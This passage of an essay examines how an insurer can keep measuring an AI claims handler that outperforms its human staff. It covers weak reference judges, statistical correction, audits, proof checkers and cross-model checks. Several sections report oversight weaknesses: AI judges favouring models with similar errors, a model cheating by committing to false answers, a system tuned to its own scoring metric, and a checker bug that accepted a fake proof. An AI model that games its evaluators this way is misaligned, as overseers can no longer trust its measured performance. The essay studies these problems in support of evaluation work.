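Rotating handlers through the unit would make it easier to staff, because nobody would have to give up AI permanently. But it would also bring in people who have just spent a year working with AI, which is the exposure that separating the unit was supposed to prevent.

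Rotation also adds random error. If handlers' long-run error rates have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, as in the earlier example, replacing all twenty with equally good people will typically move the unit's average error rate by about 0.9 points by chance. Replacing only five will typically move it by about 0.4 points. The insurer should therefore stagger replacements and give newcomers the same anchors that the leavers took. Moving handlers between types of claim within the unit spreads experience without either drawback.

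Old files can provide practice on rare cases. Ten archived subsidence claims per handler would take 2% of the unit's year and give each person more than they would otherwise see in decades. The practice files have to be different from the anchors, or the anchors will measure memory. But twenty people who rehearse subsidence every month may become better at it than ordinary handlers ever were. That is fine if management wants to compare the AI with well-prepared people, as long as the amount of practice stays the same from year to year. Otherwise, handlers' improvement under a new training programme will look like a decline in the AI.

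Some professions routinely test their members' skills. Zhou's own hospital department monitors how often each doctor finds adenomas and how long they take to withdraw the camera, and helps those with low detection rates improve. The insurer could keep a cumulative sum like the one in the Japanese study, adding 0.96 for each wrong settlement and subtracting 0.04 for each correct one, so that the total hovers around zero while the error rate stays at 4%. If the rate rises to 5%, the total should reach about 17 after two months' work, roughly twice its usual random variation.

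This test requires someone to check every settlement, and on ordinary claims the total will also rise if the work gets harder. Running the test on anchors separates fading skill from harder work, but it takes longer because there are fewer anchors. If management retrains a handler because of the test, management should record the date, since the AI's lead will probably shrink soon afterwards.

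## What can the comparison show once AI output is better than the unit's?

Suppose the insurer's AI improves until it settles 98% of claims correctly, while the unit's twenty people stay at 95%. How management uses the people's settlements then determines what it can still learn from the unit.

Management can treat the people's settlements as a competing set of answers and score both sides against ground truth, which is the correct answer or actual outcome, whether or not anyone in the comparison can produce it. The AI then correctly leads by three points. But management might instead use the people's settlements as the reference answers and score the AI against them. Every claim that the AI gets right and the people get wrong then counts as an AI error. This is tempting because the unit has already produced 10,000 answers, and investigating each claim thoroughly would cost a lot more.

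*FlowBench* (2026) tests how well people and AI can work out the effect of a movement on a pictured scene, with people entered as competitors to the models. On real scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outscored people in every category. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, it got 94.2% right and people got 87.2%. On questions about whether things were within a certain distance, it got 85.6% and people got 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so these gaps are only indicative.

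People did badly when the movement changed the answer. When it changed which object was in front, they were right 54% of the time, and every mistake was the answer that had been correct before the movement. If their answers had been used as the answer key, a perfect system would have scored 54%, and a system that ignored all movement would have scored 46% despite getting every question wrong.

Once the insurer has true answers for a sample of claims, it can score the AI without the human unit. The unit's score adds an estimate of the results management would get by giving the work back to people.

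### How better systems can finish in reverse order

Reference answers from a weaker judge can understate a good system and can also rank better systems below worse ones. In an invented example, a handler and three AI models decide whether an insurer should pay or refuse each of the same ten claims. All four get claims 1 to 7 right, and the handler gets the last three wrong. Model A also gets claim 8 right, model B gets 8 and 9, and model C gets all ten.

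| | Correct decisions | Matches with the handler on claims 1–7 | Matches on claims 8–10 | Score against the handler's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Model B | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Model C | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Each claim has only two possible decisions, so two wrong decisions on the same claim always match. Model A therefore matches the handler on claims 9 and 10, where both are wrong. Model C never shares a mistake with the handler, so it comes last. A copy of the handler would score ten out of ten with seven correct decisions.

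Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this always happens under the same conditions. If several yes-or-no classifiers are right wherever a weaker one is right, scoring them against the weaker one's answers reverses their true order. If a is a system's accuracy and h is the weaker judge's, then

score against the judge = 1 − (a − h)

so each point of real improvement costs the system a point.

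The reversal depends on the better system making no mistakes that the human judges avoid. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the judges', its expected score is ah + (1 − a)(1 − h), where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the judges'. This score rises with a as long as the judges are right more than half the time. If the judges are 95% accurate, improving the AI's accuracy from 94% to 98% raises its expected score from 89.6% to 93.2%. The scores rank the two versions of the AI correctly, but both make it look worse than the judges, who would score 100% against their own answers.

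It also matters that each claim has only two possible decisions. If the models and the handler had to decide how much to pay, they could all be wrong by different amounts. If no two wrong answers matched, models A, B and C would each score seven out of ten, and management couldn't tell them apart.

Real systems fall somewhere in between, though Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a better classifier is right on most of the cases a worse one gets right, plus some more. They also used Llama-3 70B, an AI model that was 79% accurate on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to supply the reference answers for ranking ten leading models of July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly out of order, but not fully reversed.

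A judge that is usually right can still rank two models in the wrong order. If its scores match the true scores in a share r of cases, its average can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 95% agreement, one model's average could be five points too high and another's five points too low, so management could rely on the order only if the models' true scores were more than ten points apart. For models two points apart, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

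### Correcting many cheap answers with a few true ones

The insurer can combine the unit's many answers with a small number of investigations. Let s̃ be 1 if the AI matches the people on a claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be 1 if the AI is actually right and 0 if it's wrong. Suppose N claims have only a human answer, and investigators have also established the truth for another n, chosen at random. A method known as prediction-powered inference estimates the AI's accuracy as

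θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

where the sum over i covers the N claims and the sum over j covers the n investigated ones.

For example, the AI matches the people on 94% of 9,500 claims. The insurer investigates another 500, and on these the AI matches the people 93% of the time but is right 97% of the time. The match rate therefore understates the AI's accuracy by four points, and adding them to 94% gives a corrected estimate of 98%. The 500 investigated claims alone would have given 97%. The AI matched the people slightly less often on those claims, so they seem to have been slightly less favourable to it than usual, and the corrected estimate adjusts for that.

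The method is unbiased however poor the people's answers are, but its precision depends on them:

Var(θ̂) = Var(s̃)/N + Var(s̃ − s)/n

With a large N, the first term almost vanishes. The other can be larger than the variance from using the investigations alone, in which case the people's answers have made the estimate worse. Statisticians avoid this by averaging the two estimates, giving the corrected one a weight of

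λ = Cov(s, s̃) / ((1 + n/N) Var(s̃))

and the investigations-only estimate the rest. The weight is close to zero when matching the people has little to do with being right.

With that weight and plenty of the people's answers, the variance is 1 − ρ² times what it would be from the investigations alone, where ρ is the correlation between s and s̃. The same expression appeared earlier for filtering out luck. The people's answers therefore reduce the number of investigations the insurer needs by a fraction ρ². Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same random samples unless it also uses information about what is in each case.

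### Why the saving stops at half

Their main theorem shows that ρ² can't be above 0.5 if the judge's scores agree with the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the system being judged is right. So if the insurer would need 1,000 investigations without the unit, it needs at least 500 with it, even if the unit's people settled a million claims.

When the AI and the people disagree on a yes-or-no claim, one of them is wrong. While the AI makes more mistakes than the people, most disagreements come from the AI's mistakes, so they are a useful warning. Once it makes no more mistakes than they do, at most half of the disagreements come from its mistakes. This table assumes that the people are right 95% of the time and that the two sides' mistakes are unrelated.

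| AI's accuracy | Disagreements where the AI is wrong | Investigations saved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 61% |
| 95% | 50% | 45% |
| 98% | 28% | 25% |
| 99% | 16% | 14% |

The saving shrinks further when the AI and the people make the same mistakes. If the AI is right 98% of the time and errs only on claims the people also get wrong, the people's answers save almost nothing.

Dorner and colleagues mainly studied AI judges. In their tests with yes-or-no scores, the judges cut the number of true answers needed by more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and the reduction was often far smaller. But the mathematics applies to any score that is easier to obtain than the true answer, and they extend the conclusion to crowdworkers whose majority answer is less accurate than the system they assess. It applies equally to twenty claims handlers in that position.

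The unit's answers aren't very cheap. If an investigation costs £1,000 and the insurer needs 1,000 of them, a 25% saving is worth £250,000. The unit's twenty people cost £1 million a year, so management would need other reasons to keep them.

The insurer can change some of the theorem's assumptions. One is that it investigates claims chosen at random. It could do much better by investigating the claims on which the AI and the people disagree. If the AI is right on 98% of claims, the people are right on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they would disagree on about 680 of 10,000 claims, and investigating those would uncover about 190 of the AI's 200 errors. But if the people also got wrong all 200 claims the AI got wrong, there would be 300 disagreements, and the AI would be right in every one. Management can't tell how far the mistakes overlap without also investigating a random sample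 of the claims on which both agree.

The theorem also assumes that judging a case is about as hard as handling it. Someone who can't write a good settlement may still recognise a bad one, especially if the AI shows its reasoning. So a person who grades the AI's work could judge it more accurately than one who settles the claim independently, though the AI can influence graders. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the AI, the limit rises from half of the investigations to three quarters.

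This limits how cheaply the insurer can measure the AI's average accuracy, but a single disagreement may still lead investigators to a misread clause that affects thousands of claims.

### What happened in machine translation

Translation researchers have already faced this problem, because they long used human translations as reference answers for scoring machines. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs a contest in which people also assess the translations directly. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 contest, which included professional human translations alongside the AI systems for 15 language pairs.

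Evaluators, many of them professional translators, marked the errors in each passage and, for most languages, then scored it out of 100. The negative scores for two language pairs come from a different method that deducts points for errors, so a score closer to zero is better. The table gives a range of ranks where the differences between neighbouring entries were too small to separate them.

| Language pair | Rank of human translation | Human score | Best AI score |
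|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Estonian | 1 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 1 | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 1 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 1 | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| English to Korean | 1–3 | −1.9 | −2.5 |
| English to Maasai | 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 2–3 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Czech | 3–4 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
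| Czech to Ukrainian | 4–6 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| English to Ukrainian | 5–8 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Serbian | 6 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English to Russian | 9–11 | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 9–12 | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Chinese | 11–13 | 82.1 | 88.4 |

Human translations were in the top group for only six pairs. For English to Chinese, ten AI systems ranked above the human translation, so a score based on similarity to it would have rewarded those systems for getting worse. In Icelandic the human translation was still ten points ahead and would have been a reasonable reference. The Maasai result means little, since no entry reached 10 out of 100. These systems are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

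The evaluators' scores can be wrong too. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the human translations were checked less than published or legally certified ones, and that evaluators may have had their own style preferences. On English to Chinese, the correlation between evaluators' scores was only 0.23. A researcher who re-marked 40 of the Serbian documents found that the official evaluators had missed some words that don't exist and marked some correct passages as errors. In the second marking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still clearly beat the human translation, but the human translation was about level with the next two AI systems instead of behind them.

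The organisers responded partly by making the test harder. They used a program that estimates from the original text how difficult it will be to translate, and kept the most difficult news articles, speech and social media posts. But texts that are hard for machines tend to be hard for people too, so good human references become more difficult to obtain.

WMT also reduced its reliance on human reference translations. To choose which systems people would assess, it combined automatic scores that use a human translation with scores that use only the original text and the AI's translation. In a separate contest for scoring programs, it made human translations an optional input.

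Automatic scores can be wrong for reasons other than a weak human reference. The translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human evaluators usually placed it lower. Its developers had trained it using similar automatic scores, which may explain the difference. An insurer could have the same problem if its supplier trained the AI using the scoring program that management uses to check it.

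A human translation can evidently still help a scoring program as a reference, even when it isn't the best translation available. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that large language models did well at scoring whole translation systems, but that older methods using human references were better at scoring individual passages.

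Another response was to look for particular weaknesses. WMT (2025) warns that general tests sometimes can't distinguish machine translations from human ones, and that serious flaws can get "hidden in the average". Outside researchers therefore contributed more than 72,000 passages aimed at specific difficulties, such as specialist terms or grammatical gender.

### Recognising an answer better than one's own

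Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that without an objective measure, we may not know when AI has passed us. If grandmasters had started grading a chess program's moves in 1970, their grades would have been a good guide to its strength for decades, but by the late 1990s they would have started marking winning moves as mistakes. Chess avoids this problem because programs can play each other. Those games show that programs became far better than the best people about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue.

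Most work has no equivalent of a chess match to show which side is better. Manheim gives the example of an AI that detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. Scored against the doctors' reading, the detection is a false alarm. If the cancer becomes visible a year later, someone would have to go back to the old scan to discover that the AI was right. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If doctors reject one because it looks wrong to them, nobody finds out whether it would have worked, just as a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

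The insurer could miss the moment when its AI overtakes its people even if it watched the scores closely. Suppose the claims are yes-or-no decisions, the people are right 95% of the time, and the weaker side is never right where the stronger side is wrong. As the AI's accuracy improves from 90% to 95%, its agreement with the people rises from 95% to 100%. As its accuracy improves further to 98%, agreement falls to 97%, the same as when its accuracy was 92%. A manager who relied on agreement might conclude that the AI was getting worse and go back to an older version.

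Manheim's argument is strongest for decisions like treatment, where a human veto prevents the evidence from appearing. It's weaker where the outcome appears whatever people thought of the decision. Suppose the AI blames a burst pipe on a faulty boiler and the handlers blame frost. If the pipe bursts again in July, that is evidence against the handlers' explanation.

### Harder tests and scarcer experts

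Management could try to keep up by giving both sides harder cases. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this gets increasingly expensive, because the people who can produce such cases are scarce. In their model, the information that a test question provides about AI systems is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best systems and z, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far developers or their models have already seen or prepared for the question. The function φ is largest when difficulty equals capability. Questions that every system gets right or every system gets wrong provide almost no information. If two AI models both get the same 950 of 1,000 test claims right, any comparison between them depends on the other 50. As c rises, someone has to replace the easy questions with harder ones, and Esposito and Zhang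 assume that the cost of each new question grows at an increasing rate.

Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals to train and evaluate AI. Among more than 1,000 people working in law, medicine, engineering and finance, the premium over normal pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This is good evidence that difficult evaluation work costs more on one platform, but it doesn't show how quickly the cost will rise as AI improves, which the model depends on.

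Setting a hard question doesn't always require the ability to answer it. Someone who stages a fake theft knows the claim is false, even if no handler could tell from the file. But twenty people who are right 95% of the time will struggle to write realistic disputes that are hard enough to test an AI that is right 98% of the time, while also supplying reliable answers themselves.

Automating the experts doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes AI judges that learn from experts how to assess news reporting, such as the quality of the sources an answer cites. These judges matched the experts' consensus and did much better than judges without that calibration, which lets a few experts cover far more work. But a judge that perfectly reproduces the consensus will mark down an AI's answer that is better than the consensus.

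### The human unit as a minimum standard

People can catch an AI's mistakes on work they do reliably, even if the AI is better overall. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 prompts that most people can answer without expertise. For one prompt, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

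The prompts came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

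Some of that drop is arithmetic. Anyone who is right 97% of the time on each of four independent tries will get all four right only 89% of the time, so people would lose points under the same rule. Kelly and colleagues also chose the original prompts because at least one of five models had got them wrong at least once in four tries, so the results don't measure how often AI fails at simple tasks in general. They do show that leading models in late 2026 still made mistakes on some questions whose answers hardly anyone would dispute.

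The insurer can use its unit in a similar way. It could collect 200 simple claims on which five handlers had independently reached the same decision, then give the AI four versions of each, with the names changed or the documents reordered. The AI would get credit for a claim only if it decided all four versions correctly. Claims that depend on photographs of damage would be a good place to start, given where the models in *Humanity's First Exam* went wrong.

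Handlers can be wrong even when they all agree, so management should investigate every claim that the AI fails before blaming the AI. There should be few enough claims to investigate them all, and finding that the handlers were wrong is also useful.

Such a test doesn't need rare experts, and the unit can supply new claims from its ordinary work every month, so the AI's developers can't prepare for a fixed set. Even a low failure rate would matter at the AI's scale. If 70% of its 990,000 claims a year are simple, and it gets 1% of those wrong when people almost never would, it makes about 6,900 avoidable errors a year.

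Management would learn much less from a pass than from a fail. An AI that saves £80 a claim and one that saves £200 could get the same perfect score on cracked windscreens, so the test can't measure agency loss above the human level or rank two models that both pass. It also misses mistakes that the AI and the handlers both make.

The AI could get considerably worse on difficult work and still meet the minimum standard. Suppose the people get 88% of complex claims right and the AI slips from 97% to 92%, while its results on simple claims stay the same. The AI would still be more accurate than the people on both kinds of claim, but with 297,000 complex claims a year, the insurer would make almost 15,000 more mistakes annually.

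## What can replace human output as the standard?

The insurer would miss those extra mistakes because the AI would still beat its people on every kind of claim. To notice them, management needs a standard that doesn't depend on how well twenty handlers do the job. Several exist, and some cost much less than the unit, but each suits only part of the insurer's work.

### Waiting to see what happens

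Later events can show that an AI is better at forecasting than any person, because nobody has to know the answer in advance. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI forecasting system on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench by comparing its probabilities with what later happened. This scoring required no human forecasts.

The drawback is that outcomes can take a long time to arrive. The researchers could train only on questions whose outcomes were known by the end of February 2026, which left out slower ones. An insurer that scored only the claims resolved within a year would similarly leave out its longest disputes. If a dispute takes 18 months to reach a court and the insurer replaces its AI model every six months, the ruling will be about a model that it stopped using at least a year earlier.

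Many claims never produce a clear outcome, and counting complaints instead can mislead the insurer. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 5,000 customers a year and 10% of them complain successfully, so 500 complaints are upheld. If a new model writes more convincing refusal letters and only 5% complain successfully, upheld complaints fall to 250, although just as many refusals are wrong. As with the selective labels problem, the insurer needs to investigate a random sample of the claims whose outcomes it wouldn't otherwise see.

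### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be judged without waiting or comparing them with human work. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The checker doesn't need to be able to find a proof to verify it, so it can verify proofs that no person could have produced.

Anthropic used Lean for its solution of the invariant subspace problem, which it posted on 2 December 2026. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are transformations that respect addition and scaling and can stretch things only by a limited amount. The problem is whether every such operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. The part has to be closed, meaning it includes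 its own limit points, and has to contain more than the zero point. In the five-page paper, an internal Anthropic model proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that keeps no such part.

*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts earlier claims to have solved the invariant subspace problem. In January 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. Per Enflo posted another argument for yes in 2023, which other mathematicians have not validated. A computer checks each step of a Lean proof, so nobody has to decide whose reading of a difficult argument to trust.

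A person still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one people cared about. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out, no machine checks that the Lean statement matches the paper's, and Anthropic listed small differences between the two. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check of both the proof and the statement. The auditors rebuilt the proof, and three separate checking programs accepted it. They also traced the definitions in the statement to confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces. When they deleted "closed" from the theorem, which makes it false, the proof stopped working, as it should.

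For its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic had a program confirm that the statement matched one already in Lean's main mathematical library. This check takes much less work than reading the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. Alpöge said it was more than 250,000 pages long (Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). At 100 pages a day, one person would need almost seven years to read it.

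Checking software can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean appeared to accept as a proof of the theorem. The security company had found a function for cutting up text whose compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition. Anyone who can prove that two different things are equal can prove anything. The bug was outside the core of the checker, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. The fake proof also relied on an extra assumption that Lean lists on request, whereas Go Check Yourself found only Lean's three standard assumptions in Anthropic's proof.

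### Why claims handling has no such checker

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says exact checking is possible when there is an answer to match, software tests to pass, a game to win or constraints to satisfy. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) suggests a rule of thumb for whether a task is precise enough. If two experts each wrote a checking program from the same description, any answer that passed one program should pass the other.

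A small part of the insurer's work meets that standard. Two programmers would agree on how to subtract a £250 excess from a £1,400 repair bill, or on whether a policy had expired by the date of a theft. A program could check both kinds of result across all 990,000 of the AI's claims at almost no cost.

People wouldn't agree on how to check whether an insurance customer took "reasonable care" of a bicycle. Esposito and Zhang name two features of hard test questions that apply here. Experts can't fully write down the knowledge they use, and they may disagree about the right answer until they discuss it. A program also can't tell whether the facts in a claim file are true. It could confirm that the AI applied the policy correctly to a burst pipe even if the pipe had never burst.

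Programs that check everyday work are often less reliable than they look. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites research in which weak software tests accepted faulty code, and an audit that found flawed outcome checks in seven out of ten tests of AI agents.

### Counting a few ballots by hand

When no program can check the work, people can check a sample of it. Elections are a good model because machines count millions of ballots and officials can test the result by examining a small share of them.

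In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand. Colorado began using these audits statewide in 2017.

Suppose machines report that one of two candidates won by 55% to 45%. A ballot that the machine gave to the wrong candidate changes the lead by two votes, so the result can be wrong only if the machines misread at least 5% of ballots. Officials draw ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's record of it. If the machines had misread 5%, the chance of drawing 59 ballots without finding an error would be

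0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

About 60 matching ballots are enough for a 5% risk limit, whether 100,000 people voted or ten million. If officials find an error, they draw more. Some voting systems keep no record of individual ballots, so officials can only check whether the sample favours the reported winner, which takes about 600 ballots on average for the same margin.

Audits of machine-counted ballots work because the sample is random, the true answer is defined (the marks on the paper), and almost anyone can recognise it. The machines must also finish counting before anyone draws the sample, or someone who knew the sample could tamper with the ballots outside it.

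The insurer can easily meet the conditions on sampling by drawing claims at random after the AI has settled them. Suppose the AI's true error rate is 2% and management wants evidence that it is below 4%. If management accepts a 5% chance of false reassurance, investigating about 480 claims would give it that evidence four times in five. At £1,000 per investigation, this costs about £480,000, roughly half as much as the human unit. The insurer would need to investigate almost the same number of claims if the AI settled ten million.

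The true answer is harder to obtain for a claim than for a ballot. If investigators misjudge 1% of yes-or-no claims, an AI that errs on 2% of them will appear to err on about 3%, and a perfect AI will appear to err on 1%. As the AI improves, the investigators' mistakes make up a larger share of its measured errors. Management can have a second team recheck every apparent error, but that won't uncover mistakes that the AI and the investigators share.

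The insurer also has no equivalent of a full hand count. Election officials who find too many errors can count all the ballots, which is why they can promise a limit on the risk. An insurer whose audit fails can't reopen 990,000 claims, so it learns that something is wrong but can't correct every result.

### When is checking easier than doing?

An investigator who is no better than the AI at settling claims may still be able to audit it, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. In July 2026, Alpöge and Anthropic's Fable 5 disproved the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. Under the conjecture, a certain kind of polynomial map, a rule that moves points using only addition and multiplication, can always be reversed by another such map. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that they found one map in three dimensions that meets the conjecture's condition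 but can't be reversed. A mathematician can check this by calculating that the condition holds and that two different points end up in the same place. According to Fortune (2026), they found the map on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified it by the next morning in London.

Claims handling has similar cases. If the AI refuses a claim because its invoice number also appears on twelve other claims, a handler can look at the thirteen invoices in a few minutes, even though finding them may have required searching every claim the insurer had ever received.

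But when the AI approves a claim because it found nothing suspicious, it has no invoices to show, and an auditor who wants to be sure has to repeat the search. Similarly, a single example was enough to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, while a proof would have had to cover every possible map. The insurer can therefore check the AI's accusations of fraud cheaply, but has to spend most of its audit budget on the claims the AI approved.

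### Comparing one AI with another

The insurer could replace the human standard with an older version of its own AI, a model from a rival developer or a contest between many models. At £2 a claim, running another model on the unit's 10,000 claims costs £20,000 a year, compared with £1 million for the human staff.

An old version of the AI, kept unchanged, doesn't get tired, resign or lose its skills. Like the human unit, it can help management tell whether the current AI got worse or the claims got harder, as long as the supplier agrees to keep it running. But the comparison can't show a fault that both versions share. If the supplier rewarded both for closing claims quickly, both may skip the same check. The old version also falls further behind each year, so beating it becomes as low a standard as beating the people.

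A rival's model is more useful for finding mistakes, provided it makes different ones. Suppose both models decide 98% of yes-or-no claims correctly, and the insurer investigates every disagreement.

| Share of the AI's errors that the rival also makes | Disagreements in 10,000 claims | AI errors that investigators find, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (what chance alone would produce) | 392 | 196 |
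| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 90% | 40 | 20 |

Models from different developers do seem to share errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often 130 models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. Their measure builds on this formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. It matters because two very accurate models would agree most of the time even then. In the table's middle row, the models agree on 98% of claims and would agree on 96.08% by chance, so κ is about 0.49. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for how confident each model is and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

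The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with other developers' models in its group. The more accurate models had more similar errors. The trend held within individual subjects, and the difficulty of the questions didn't explain much of it. These models date from early 2025 or before, and a multiple-choice test is very different from a disputed claim, so the insurer should measure the overlap in errors itself by investigating a random sample of claims on which the two models agree.

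Using the rival to grade settlements introduces another bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

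Graders can also be checked against each other without an answer key, which is the subject of *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025). If two graders disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no claims, they have made at least 20 mistakes between them, so they can't both be 95% accurate. If they agree on everything, though, they could both be right or both be wrong.

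Models could also set each other problems. In one design, the models take turns writing a yes-or-no question and committing to an answer, and the others estimate how likely each answer is. The writer earns points when the others' estimates are far apart, and the others earn points when their estimates are close to the committed answer. A question like "Am I thinking of an even number?" earns its writer little, because all sensible models will give similar estimates. The test gets harder as the models improve, and it needs no human judge.

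A model writing a question can cheat by committing to a false answer, which may divide the other models as effectively as a hard question would. The resulting ratings are also relative, so they might show which of eleven models is strongest but not whether that model pays the amount due under a policy. A model's rating can fall because stronger ones have joined. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, call a reference group of AI models "very volatile" for that reason.

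They propose a fixed scale based on how many people can do a task. If a share p of the world's population would succeed, the task's level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B sets the size of each step. With B = 10, a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3. The researchers estimate p from published results of school and reasoning tests, using a language model to adjust for differences between the people who took them and everyone else. This avoids paying for a new human baseline each time, but there is no level for a task that nobody can do, and school tests don't include subsidence claims.

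### Catching an AI in a contradiction

Two answers may obviously contradict each other even if nobody can tell whether either is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. The model must then put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or higher. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and we know this before the tournament starts.

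Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess much better than any person, by checking whether its evaluations were consistent. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. The researchers did this to 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's scores, which range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The scores for the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Even a beginner can see that such scores contradict each other, without knowing which one is right.

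Making Leela stronger by letting it search eight times as many moves cut its failures to between a third and a seventh of their previous number, but didn't eliminate them. Searching deliberately for bad cases found up to nine times more failures than picking positions at random. The insurer should therefore search for contradictions if it wants to fix them, but check random claims if it wants to know how common they are.

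The insurer could test the AI by changing a customer's name, which shouldn't affect the payment, or by adding a second damaged carpet, which shouldn't reduce it. If the AI gives two different answers in a share v of the name-change pairs, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so its average error rate across all the name-change pairs is at least v/2. If 3% of the pairs are inconsistent, the error rate is at least 1.5%. Testing 1,000 pairs would cost £4,000.

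Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. An AI that refused every claim would be perfectly consistent. Yuan and colleagues found a real example when they tested several ways of reconciling an AI's contradictory forecasts. A language model with no special training removed every contradiction they measured but increased the forecasts' average error (the Brier score) by 4%. Their own method, which trained a model to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast, removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the type, and made the forecasts 9.3% more accurate.

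One type of consistency can also get worse while others improve. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used ten consistency checks, designed by Paleka and colleagues, on questions about events as late as 2028. Training a small model to forecast reduced most types of contradiction. But the model got worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Those violations rose by 37% or 46%, depending on the measure. An insurer that runs only one type of check could easily miss this.

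### Giving the human unit AI tools

Management could also measure the AI against people who use AI tools instead of people working unaided. If handlers with AI tools settle 98.5% of claims correctly and the AI alone settles 98%, they set a higher standard than either the AI or the handlers alone.

A broader argument supports measuring people and AI together. Tests that set AI alone against people alone reward developers for replacing workers, but not for building AI that asks good questions or explains itself. In many jobs, people will use AI anyway, so the principal cares about how well the two perform together. Testing them together can also reveal harm that testing the AI alone would miss, for example if handlers stop reading files because the AI is usually right.

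That is a good reason to measure teams, but a team can't replace a shadow unit. In the last section's example, handlers working alone would expose about 190 of the AI's 200 errors in 10,000 claims by disagreeing with it. If they accept the AI's answer on 80% of claims, they will expose only about 38. The team might still get excellent results, but management would lose most of its independent evidence about the AI.

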